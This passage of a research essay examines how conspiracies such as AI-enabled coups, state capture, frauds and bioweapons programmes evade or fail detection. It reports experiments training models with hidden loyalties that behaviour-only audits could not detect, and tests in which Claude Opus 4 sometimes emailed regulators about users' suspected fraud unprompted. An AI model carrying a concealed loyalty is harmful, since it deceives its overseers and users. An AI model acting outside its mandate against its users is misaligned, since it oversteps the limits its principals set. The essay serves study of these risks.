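*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes one of these experiments, in which Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a freely available model, to favour a chosen principal under certain conditions. Auditors who could study only the models' behaviour failed to tell them apart from ordinary models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took. This is good evidence that questioning a model is a poor test. It is weaker evidence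 about auditors who can also examine a model's internal workings and training data, the access that Forethought recommends.

In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. This shows how a bias towards one person might look in a public product. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's information about its own origins. Nobody has shown that anyone planted it, and it was visible enough for people to notice.

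Banerjee is fairly optimistic about defence, arguing in the 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that planted loyalties should be easier to catch than bad goals that emerge by accident in training. Every planted loyalty has a beneficiary, and auditors can test a model for loyalty to each candidate. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 people including technical insiders. A plotter would probably also need AI researchers to do the work, and would have to instruct them in plain language that other people could monitor. Investigators who caught a plotter could shut that person out of the industry, whereas fixing one accidental fault does not stop the next training run from producing another.

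All of this depends on companies keeping proper records and checking them. Banerjee is not confident that they do. The four main defences are secure infrastructure, audits of training data, audits of models, and monitoring of models in use, and Banerjee and Aarne call all of them "significantly underdeveloped".

The leader of an AI company would face other difficulties. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might test a stored copy of the model years later with better methods. Armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than one general model, and it might be impossible to keep a hidden loyalty working across all of them. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested that an executive who had built an AI that could deceive everybody else would have reason to fear that it was deceiving the executive too. Davidson thought a company's private tests might settle that doubt, but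 agreed that leaders who took the danger seriously would hesitate.

A head of state has fewer of these problems, because they can openly demand AI systems that are loyal to them and call the demand legitimate. Openly loyal systems therefore seem a more likely route to a coup in the near term than secretly loyal ones, even though secret loyalty has received more technical research.

### Safeguards

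Forethought recommends measures for companies and governments. Many help against more than one risk factor, so the table lists each under the factor where it matters most.

| Risk factor | AI companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal to one leader | Train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups; put the same limits in government contracts | Divide control of military AI among several people; ban partisan uses of government AI |
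| Hidden loyalties | Let outsiders audit models, training data and code; apply security rules to senior executives too | Require audits; buy military AI from several independent developers |
| Exclusive access | Share strong systems with staff, auditors and, where safe, the public; disclose what they can do and who uses them | Give the legislature oversight as well as the executive; supervise weapons research; avoid merging AI development into one project |

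Dividing control of military AI would restore some of the protection that automation removes. If large groups of robots needed several officers' approval to act, a plotter would again have to persuade people who might refuse. Forethought also raises, more tentatively, the idea of banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave any domestic uprising to human troops. Davidson suggests having one company's AI control a robot while a rival company's AI can shut it down.

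Training AI to obey the law is hard because somebody has to decide what the law means in a disputed case. A committee that the systems always deferred to could stage the coup itself, and having the systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules would give those people the power. Forethought has no complete answer and recommends testing the rules beforehand against as many strange cases as possible. Filan objected that perfect obedience to the law could make countries too stable, since the United States began with an illegal revolt. Davidson accepted that a government that automates its army in effect decides in advance whose side the army takes in a constitutional crisis.

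### Objections and replies

Armed forces may automate too slowly for such a coup to happen soon. Forethought agrees that they will be cautious but expects competition between states to make them automate faster. It also notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a partly automated army might be enough. This second point is less convincing for an established democracy, because if most soldiers expected the government to survive, they might well fight the few robot units attacking it.

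Competition between AI companies offers another protection. A hidden loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to appear in another's, so a government could have the models check each other's work. Davidson thinks two companies of similar ability would provide much of the benefit. But one might pull far ahead, particularly once AI does most AI research, and Banerjee considers this more likely than not. Competition also does little against a president who controls what the army buys, because rival companies cannot install their own software on the government's robots.

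Audits may also improve. Forethought supports auditing research but warns that a company with a large lead might be the only organisation able to inspect its own models. Better audits would still help, even if they came late, because plotters could not be sure that a hidden loyalty would stay hidden.

The most serious objection is that the people the safeguards are meant to restrain may have the power to remove them. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. The point about opportunists is persuasive, but the one about contracts is weaker. Davidson told AXRP that companies might have little bargaining power against a government that demanded unrestricted AI.

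Leaders could also misuse the safeguards. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the authors' post introducing their work, warned that politicians might cite the danger to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Someone replied that only one small group can win such a contest, so nearly everyone does better by preventing it. Forethought similarly argues that people who do not know who will be able to seize power all have reason to support protections. That argument is weaker for a sitting head of state, who has a much better idea than most people of who that might be.

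Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% but called the number "very made up". Part of the reasoning was that two uncertain steps each had a 40% chance, which multiply to 16%. Davidson also wondered whether the total should be higher because a president or a company could each attempt a coup. Davidson considers the danger greater in countries such as China and Russia, where rulers have already removed most checks on their power, and said that preventing a coup there sometimes feels "a bit hopeless".

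## State capture and large frauds

A coup replaces a government within hours or days. In state capture, a small group gains control slowly by paying the people who run a state's institutions, which stay in place. Corporate frauds are smaller, but the people behind them face a similar problem. They have to avoid detection by auditors, regulators and journalists for years, and any accomplice could give them away.

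### What state capture means

The term "state capture" comes from research on countries moving from communism to market economies. In *Seize the state, seize the day*, a World Bank paper from 2000, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann found that some firms in these countries could shape laws and regulations in their own favour, with great harm to everyone else. They called the result a "capture economy". A firm that captures a state pays to shape the rules themselves, whereas everyday corruption involves, for example, paying an inspector to overlook a breach of them.

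In *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann explain that they developed the concept of state capture to understand the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Researchers at first looked mainly at captors outside the government, but according to R4D's article and dataset *State Capture Matters*, many now include officials as well. This affects the comparison with human groups, because a firm that buys a ministry resembles the well-resourced conspiracy, while an intelligence chief who does the same already has state powers.

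### Peru under Montesinos

Vladimiro Montesinos captured the Peruvian state from inside the government. The army had expelled him on charges of selling secrets to the United States, and he had later worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Alberto Fujimori, who won the presidency in 1990 without a political organisation of his own, put him in charge of the intelligence service. Montesinos demanded receipts from the people he bribed, had some of them sign contracts, and filmed the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to secure a third term for Fujimori.

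| Who took the bribes | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Opposition members of congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three biggest recipients | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly guesswork, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of them. The table also omits favours, such as jobs for relatives, help with lawsuits and government advertising.

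These payments come to roughly $3.5 million a month, or a little over $40 million a year. The well-resourced conspiracy has about $1 billion a year, so it could pay such bribes more than ten times over, even if prices have doubled since 2000. The bribes would cost more in a richer country, but money was clearly not what made the Peruvian state hard to capture.

Owners of television channels were richer than judges, which partly explains why their bribes were larger. McMillan and Zoido think the number of people Montesinos needed explains more. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change parties and another five to stay and inform on their colleagues. These were 17 of the 69 opposition members, and none of them could ask for much because plenty of others were for sale. In the Supreme Court he needed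 three of the five judges. But he needed every widely watched television channel, because a single one could broadcast what the others left out, so each owner could hold out for a high price.

Television also mattered because viewers knew that others had seen the same news. A citizen who dislikes an abuse of power has little reason to protest alone, but protest is safer when everyone knows that others know about the abuse too. Soldiers deciding whether to join a coup face the same kind of coordination problem.

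McMillan and Zoido put their argument in terms of the value *V*(*M*, *J*) that Montesinos got from control, where *M* is 1 if he controlled the media and 0 if not, and *J* does the same for the judges. Their account is that

*V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) > 0, and *V*(0, 1) = 0

Control of the judges was useless without control of the media, because bad publicity could bring down the whole scheme. Media control was useful even without the judges, though it was more useful with them.

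The prices are good evidence of what Montesinos believed, but he was wrong about at least one outlet. He did not bribe the cable station Channel N, perhaps because it had only tens of thousands of viewers, or perhaps because its owners, the family behind the newspaper *El Comercio*, cared too much about their reputation to take a bribe. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a tape at a press conference of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to support President Fujimori. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly. The bribed channels then broadcast it too, despite threats from Montesinos, possibly because so many people had already heard about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Police in Venezuela arrested Montesinos, and more than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges over their part in the network.

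Nobody knows how the tape left Montesinos's office. He recorded himself paying bribes because no court would enforce them and he could not trust the people he paid. The tapes gave him a hold over those people by proving that they had taken his money, although they were also evidence against him. They also made it dangerous for Fujimori to dismiss him.

A private group could not have copied everything Montesinos did, so Peru is better evidence about what a state programme can do than about a private conspiracy. He tapped the telephones of enemies and allies and watched live pictures from hidden cameras in the congress and the courts. When Baruch Ivcher's Channel 2 began to investigate the intelligence service in 1997, the interior ministry took away his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a compliant judge gave control of the channel to minority shareholders.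 Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months before he lost his citizenship.

### South Africa and the Zondo Commission

South Africa's experience is closer to the original meaning of state capture, because the main captors were businessmen. A judicial commission under Raymond Zondo began hearings in 2018 and published its findings in 2022. It concluded that the Gupta brothers, friends of President Jacob Zuma, had influenced the choice of ministers and state-company executives, and that those companies had then given contracts to firms linked to the family. The commission counted about 57 billion rand (roughly $3.5 billion) of public spending tainted by capture. Nearly all of it was at Transnet, which runs ports and freight railways, and the electricity company Eskom. At least 15 billion rand went to the Guptas' businesses. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing.

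Some of the people the Guptas approached said so publicly. Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, said in 2016 that they had offered him the job of finance minister. Journalists published a large collection of leaked emails the following year. Zuma resigned in February 2018 after his own party turned against him.

A human conspiracy can capture a state, at least where the courts and parties are weak enough and the president goes along with it. Keeping control seems harder. Both governments fell after the public saw convincing evidence, and in each case an official who refused to cooperate helped bring that about.

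### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company from a suburb of Munich, started in 1999 and earned much of its early income from online gambling and pornography. McCrum (2020) explains in *Wirecard*, a Financial Times timeline, that the company bought a bank in 2006. The unusual mix of banking and other business made its accounts hard to compare with its rivals' accounts, and investors came to rely on Wirecard's own adjusted figures. By 2018 it was one of the 30 companies in Germany's main share index.

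In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion supposedly held in accounts at two Asian banks. DW's *Wirecard shares plunge as €1.9 billion goes missing* reports that the banks had told EY they could not match the account numbers. Markus Braun, the chief executive, suggested that Wirecard itself might be the victim of a fraud, but soon resigned. On 22 June his successor, James Freis, said the money had in all probability never existed, according to Central Banking's *German regulator faces questions after Wirecard admits huge possible fraud*. The missing sum exceeded the company's total debt the previous September, which McCrum and Storbeck put at €1.8 billion. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June.

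People had been warning about Wirecard for 12 years. Shareholders attacked its accounts in 2008, and German authorities prosecuted two of the critics for not disclosing their own positions in its shares. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported malpractice at Wirecard's Singapore office. BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by investigating the newspaper for market manipulation. In February police in Singapore raided the office, and BaFin banned investors from short selling Wirecard shares (betting that their price will fall) for two months. MoneyWeek's *What exactly is going on in the Wirecard scandal?* calls the ban unprecedented. BaFin also filed a criminal complaint against journalists, and Wirecard sued the newspaper.

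The regulator, BaFin, had some reason to suspect the critics, because short sellers profit when a share price falls and so have a motive to spread false rumours. But the same motive leads them to look for real frauds that other people have no reason to investigate. BaFin seems to have paid more attention to who was making the accusations than to whether they were true.

Several other organisations could have stopped Wirecard sooner. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Germany split the checking of company accounts between BaFin and a private panel. BTW Media reports that the European markets regulator, ESMA, later found faults in how German supervisors chose companies to examine and how far those examinations went. When investigators examined the business that Wirecard said it did through partner companies, they found missing transaction records, incomplete contracts and customers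 whose identity nobody had verified. In April 2020 the accounting firm KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to clear its name, reported that it could not confirm the profits from that business.

*Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion. That is close to Wirecard's peak market value, so much of it is probably share value that no real business ever supported. Braun is still on trial in Munich with two other defendants and denies the charges. In September 2026 the judges called his claim to be a victim baseless (*Wirecard-Prozess*, Ostfriesen-Zeitung), and the verdict is scheduled for 14 January 2027 (*Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, Heute, 2026). Another suspect, the former chief operating officer Jan Marsalek, fled in 2020.

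If the prosecutors are right, a handful of people deceived a company with more than 5,000 employees, most of whom did real work and knew nothing of the fraud. The group mainly needed each auditor and regulator in Germany to assume that somebody else had checked, so it did not have to be cleverer than all of them.

### How frauds come to light

Case studies such as Wirecard cover only frauds that were discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undiscovered, using the aftermath of the energy company Enron's collapse in 2001. Enron's collapse also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and about a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen. Those companies all had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers now had good reason to look for problems in their accounts.

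Suppose that a share *f* of companies were committing fraud before the scandal, whichever auditor they used. In normal times a share *d* of those frauds comes to light, so investigators expose fraud at a share *fd* of companies. Among Andersen's former clients they found a larger share *D* of the frauds, which gives *fD*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

*fd* / *fD* = *d* / *D*

Both exposure rates are public, so anyone can calculate this ratio. Since *D* cannot exceed 1, the true detection rate *d* cannot exceed the ratio. Dyck and colleagues estimate the ratio at 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. By that estimate, at most about a third of corporate frauds come to light, and the share is lower if some frauds at Andersen's clients escaped the extra scrutiny.

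From this they calculate that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7% to 14%. They assume that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and earlier studies and their own comparisons support this assumption. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle these cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. Other definitions give detection rates as high as 0.52, which still leaves nearly half of the misconduct undetected.

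The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects the best-known figures on how the other frauds get caught. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, described by investigators, in which people had defrauded their own employer. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and internal audits, the next most common source, exposed 15%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months. It had lasted 11 months where the employer had a formal way to report suspicions and 17 months where it had none.

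Accomplices were common. In 49% of the cases at least two people took part, and bigger groups did more damage:

| Number of people involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that people who work together can get around controls that would stop one person. But larger frauds may also need more people, so the table does not prove that adding an accomplice increases the loss. ACFE counts only discovered frauds, so its data cannot show whether groups are caught more often than people acting alone.

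### Secrecy as a quantity

Every additional accomplice could reveal the secret. The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to quantify this risk with a formula. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would involve too many people to stay secret, but the formula also applies to real plots.

Let *p* be the chance that any one conspirator gives the secret away in a year, deliberately or by accident. If *N* people know it and act independently, the chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The standard formula for random events at a constant rate, the Poisson process, then gives the chance of exposure within *t* years:

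*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

The formula applies only if the number of conspirators stays the same. Grimes had also used it for groups that shrink as members die, and some of the resulting curves showed a conspiracy becoming less likely to have been exposed as time passed. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that this is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, accepted the point and replaced the single rate with a sum over time, which did not change the result for a constant group. He used the corrected version again in 2021 in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

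Grimes's formula also uses a probability as if it were a rate, though this makes little difference in practice. The rate can therefore never exceed one a year, and the chance of exposure within a year can never exceed 63%, even if ten million people know the secret. Adding up the individual rates would avoid this limit and give 1 − exp(−*pNt*). For 100,000 people over ten years, the chance would be 98% instead of 96%, and for 1,000 people the two versions agree almost exactly.

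Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had had a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. They were the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (up to 30,000 people for six years), the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people for 25 years), and misleading forensic work at the FBI (500 people for six years). The first two give a *p* of about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as much. Grimes used the lowest value, to be generous to the conspirators. The table shows what the formula gives for each over ten years.

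| People who know the secret | Chance of exposure, *p* = 4 in a million | Chance of exposure, *p* = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 32% | Over 99% |
| 100,000 | 96% | Over 99% |

The choice of *p* matters a great deal for the well-resourced conspiracy of 1,000 people, but hardly at all for a plot of 100,000, which almost certainly fails either way. In the discussion below nmrqip's comment, the writer Martin Robbins argued that three examples this far apart cannot support a general value of *p*, and that seems right for a group of 1,000. Montesinos's network, with 1,400 people over ten years, has the same problem. The lower value of *p* gives it a 5% chance of exposure and the higher one 95%, so its exposure does not tell us much about either value.

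A deeper objection is that all three secrets came out. The data cannot include conspiracies that stayed secret, so the estimate of *p* may be too high. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks other choices lower the estimate by more. For instance, the figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's whole staff. If only a tenth of them knew, *p* would be ten times higher, and a conspiracy of 1,000 would have a 33% chance of exposure in ten years.

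Nobody can say which error is larger without knowing how many secrets are still hidden, but we can estimate how much the hidden ones matter. Suppose that for every conspiracy that came out, two others of the same size stayed secret for just as long, in line with Dyck and colleagues' estimate for corporate fraud. The estimate of *p* would fall to about a third of its original value. A group of 100,000 would still have a 71% chance of exposure within ten years, and a group of 1,000 about 1%. The claim that very large conspiracies fail therefore holds up fairly well, but the formula gives much less reason to think that a loyal group of 1,000 would fail.

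The people in Grimes's examples were also unlike most plotters. Many NSA staff believed that PRISM was lawful, and they risked prison if they talked. Someone who discovers that an employer is planning a mass killing has a far stronger reason to speak. But a cult or criminal gang selects its members for loyalty and may punish the families of those who talk. *p* must differ greatly between such groups, and nobody has measured it for them.

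The Wirecard and FBI cases also cast doubt on Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to end a conspiracy. Wirecard survived years of detailed accusations, and the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before anything happened. If people believed only one leak in ten, the chance that a leak would end a conspiracy of 100,000 people would drop from 96% to 32%. Montesinos's control of television had a similar effect. Many Peruvians suspected that the government was corrupt, but for years hardly any of them saw proof.

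### AI-assisted fraud and the need for accomplices

If AI replaced human accomplices, fewer people would know the secret. A plot that needed 100,000 people would have little chance of staying hidden, but one that needed 100 people and a great deal of AI labour might well succeed, provided the AI did not report it. ACFE's figures suggest that the benefit would be limited in ordinary fraud. Tips expose 43% of the cases that come to light, and 55% of those tips come from employees, so employees' tips account for just under a quarter of detected cases. Customers, suppliers and banks would still notice missing money. A fraudster who also replaced the auditors and managers would avoid more checks, but few companies have given those jobs to AI.

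In the AI-assisted frauds that prosecutors and companies have documented since the start of 2025, AI replaced some participants but not others. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against five people over $703 million in claims to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products, so they did not need the patients' real consent. But the alleged scheme still relied on laboratories and equipment suppliers to submit the claims, and on people to move the money.

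For years, North Korea has placed workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the government. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described workers who used its model Claude to pass interviews and do the daily work, though they could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. The need to train workers had limited how many the government could send. AI eased that limit, but the scheme also needs people inside the United States. In July 2025, an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for her part in an earlier operation. She had kept company laptops in her Arizona home to make the workers appear to be in the country, which helped them get jobs at 309 American businesses and earn $17 million.

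AI can also make an accomplice unnecessary by deceiving someone who already has access. In March 2025 the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore transferred about $499,000 after a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. A thief would once have needed a corrupt insider to get such a payment approved, but this director was honest and went to the police after becoming suspicious. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money. Such deception works better for a single theft than for a plot that has to last ten years, because people who discover they have been tricked have good reason to report it.

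Conspirators who use a commercial AI system also risk being detected by the company that runs it. Anthropic learned of the North Korean workers by monitoring its own service, and it banned their accounts. The AI itself may also report them. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists when it found evidence of serious fraud in a company's files, if it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. Anthropic regarded this as a risk because the model could report users by mistake. For a conspiracy that depends on secrecy, though, such a model has a *p* well above zero.

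Companies are using AI against fraud too. ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* lists phishing and scam detection among the uses of generative AI in anti-fraud work. Better detection could offset some of what fraudsters gain from AI, but it would not help much in a case like Wirecard, where the people who should have acted had already been warned.

None of these cases shows one person running a fraud on Wirecard's scale with AI replacing every accomplice. If that were starting to happen, the median loss caused by a person acting alone should rise from its present $55,000 towards the $324,000 caused by groups of three or more. ACFE's 2026 figures are too early to show this change because they cover investigations up to September 2025, and the typical fraud had already been running for a year when somebody noticed it.

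## Biological weapons: a rich cult, a state programme and trials with AI

Bribing a judge or faking a bank balance takes no rare technical skill, so the people behind state capture and fraud mainly had to worry about honest officials and accomplices who talked. Biological weapons, which use germs or the poisons they produce, also require difficult laboratory work. Some of the groups that tried to make them had plenty of money and loyal staff, so their history shows how much money and loyalty can achieve when skill is scarce. AI companies and outside researchers have run trials to measure how much of that skill AI can supply.

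### Three attempts

Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and release anthrax or other airborne biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran one in the 1990s. In the other, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and senators in 2001. The table compares both with Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the Soviet Union's work on biological weapons.

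| | Aum Shinrikyo | Biopreparat | Anthrax letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cult worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or $1 billion by some estimates | Close to $1 billion in 1990 for the whole Soviet programme, by one insider's estimate | Very little, if the FBI is right about the culprit |
| Staff | A small team in a cult with about 10,000 members in Japan | About 30,000 at its peak | One person |
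| Time | About five years | Nearly 20 years | Weeks, after some 20 years of professional experience |
| Outcome | Several attempted attacks, no known deaths | Weapons in large quantities, no confirmed use in war | Five deaths and 17 other people ill |

Aum is the closest real case to the well-resourced conspiracy. It had money, secrecy and members with science degrees, and for years the police hardly interfered. Its attacks with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, killed more than 20 people in 1994 and 1995. Its biological programme failed to produce a weapon capable of mass casualties, although *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes its resources as impressive, its personnel as dedicated and its motivation as high. But Aum had at most a tenth of the conspiracy's money and half its time, and only a few of its members worked on biology.

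The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat soon after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The insider's estimate in the table comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head. His figure is close to the $1 billion a year that the conspiracy could spend, although a dollar bought more in 1990. Biopreparat had far more staff, however. If 30,000 people worked there for 15 years, they put in 450,000 person-years, 45 times what the conspiracy has.

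The weapons also endangered people nearby. In 1979 an accident at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, more than twice as many as the sarin attacks and the anthrax letters combined.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence by itself could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one experienced specialist with access to a government laboratory did more harm with germs than a rich cult did in five years.

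### Why money was not enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a researcher on weapons proliferation at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that analysts give too little attention to intangible factors, which held back small state programmes and Aum as well as larger programmes. A later book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It explains that living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so the work depends heavily on specialised knowledge.

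Much of that knowledge is hard to write down. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still spoil the dish, because the recipe does not describe what an experienced cook notices. Laboratory workers learn these skills by practising beside someone who has them. A group that buys every book and piece of equipment still lacks this experience, and may not realise what it is missing.

Aum succeeded with chemical weapons and failed with biological ones. The comparison is unusually direct because the cult's leader, wealth and need for secrecy were the same in both efforts. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) examined the two programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Their research included interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

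Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas with biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The comparison is imperfect because different scientists led the two programmes, and the chemists may have been better at their jobs.

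Management mattered too. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, could start a project with a single order. But his devoted followers had little reason to tell him that his projects were failing, and he chose people at least partly for their loyalty. States also have management problems. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the chapter on the Soviet programme is subtitled "Failed Integration" and the one on the American programme "Scientific Progress, Operational Failure". Biopreparat was therefore a success only compared with Aum. It made weapons but achieved less than its size and budget might suggest.

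Secrecy makes both problems worse. Scientists in a hidden programme cannot ask outside colleagues for advice or hire openly, and their managers may forbid them to discuss the work with each other. Keeping the group small makes a leak less likely under Grimes's formula, but it also leaves the group with less experience and fewer people to learn from, so it may be unable to do the work.

A state can partly avoid this dilemma because it can survive being found out. For 30,000 people over 15 years, the formula gives an 82% chance of exposure at the lower of Grimes's leak rates, although many of the staff did not know what their work was for and so had no secret to tell. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, did defect to Britain in 1989. The programme carried on for about three more years because no foreign police force could raid its laboratories, whereas exposure would have ended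 a private group at once.

Aum's main constraint was therefore probably skill and organisation rather than money. An AI adviser could offer expert knowledge without adding another person who might talk, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI would relieve this constraint. In an interview that George Mason University (2024) summarised, she argued that new tools, including AI, do not overcome the knowledge barrier, because people need new expertise to deal with the problems the tools create.

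### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.) They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off.

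All participants had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff gave safety training but did not teach anyone how to do the work. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks.

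Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). AI made no significant difference on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. 69% of the AI group succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 80% to 63%, which was significant. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

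Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and its upper end makes a gain of more than about 2.6 times unlikely, at least for novices using those models.

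The trial was too small to show much more, because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but few did. At that rate, an AI that doubled a person's odds of finishing would have produced nine or ten finishers instead of five, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that difference.

Participants' views of the tools fit the idea that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a text has to describe. People who used AI more did no better with the cells than people who used it less. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

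The 5% and 6% figures do not measure a novice's chance of making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, set the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and simplified some of them.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference in a study that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight collections of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it.

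AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper's main figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), overstates this change because it is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer with AI by the odds without it.

Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores for four sets of questions. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of them. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison favours the novices.

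AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes rejected good answers. AI showed no benefit on one long task, where novices scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it. All the participants in that task had received the key research paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left participants to read the literature without having to search it. If so, some of AI's value in other tasks came from finding the right source. A missing instruction and some refusals by the models also affected the long task, so it is weak evidence by itself.

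The two studies used different people, tasks and measures, so their results do not combine into one number. In these studies, AI helped a great deal with knowledge that people can write down and much less with skills they have to practise, which is roughly what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account would predict.

### Biologists with PhDs

The best evidence about trained scientists comes from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of each new model. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, covers two trials. All the participants had PhDs in biology or similar training but no background in weapons or defence, and the model they used had its safeguards removed.

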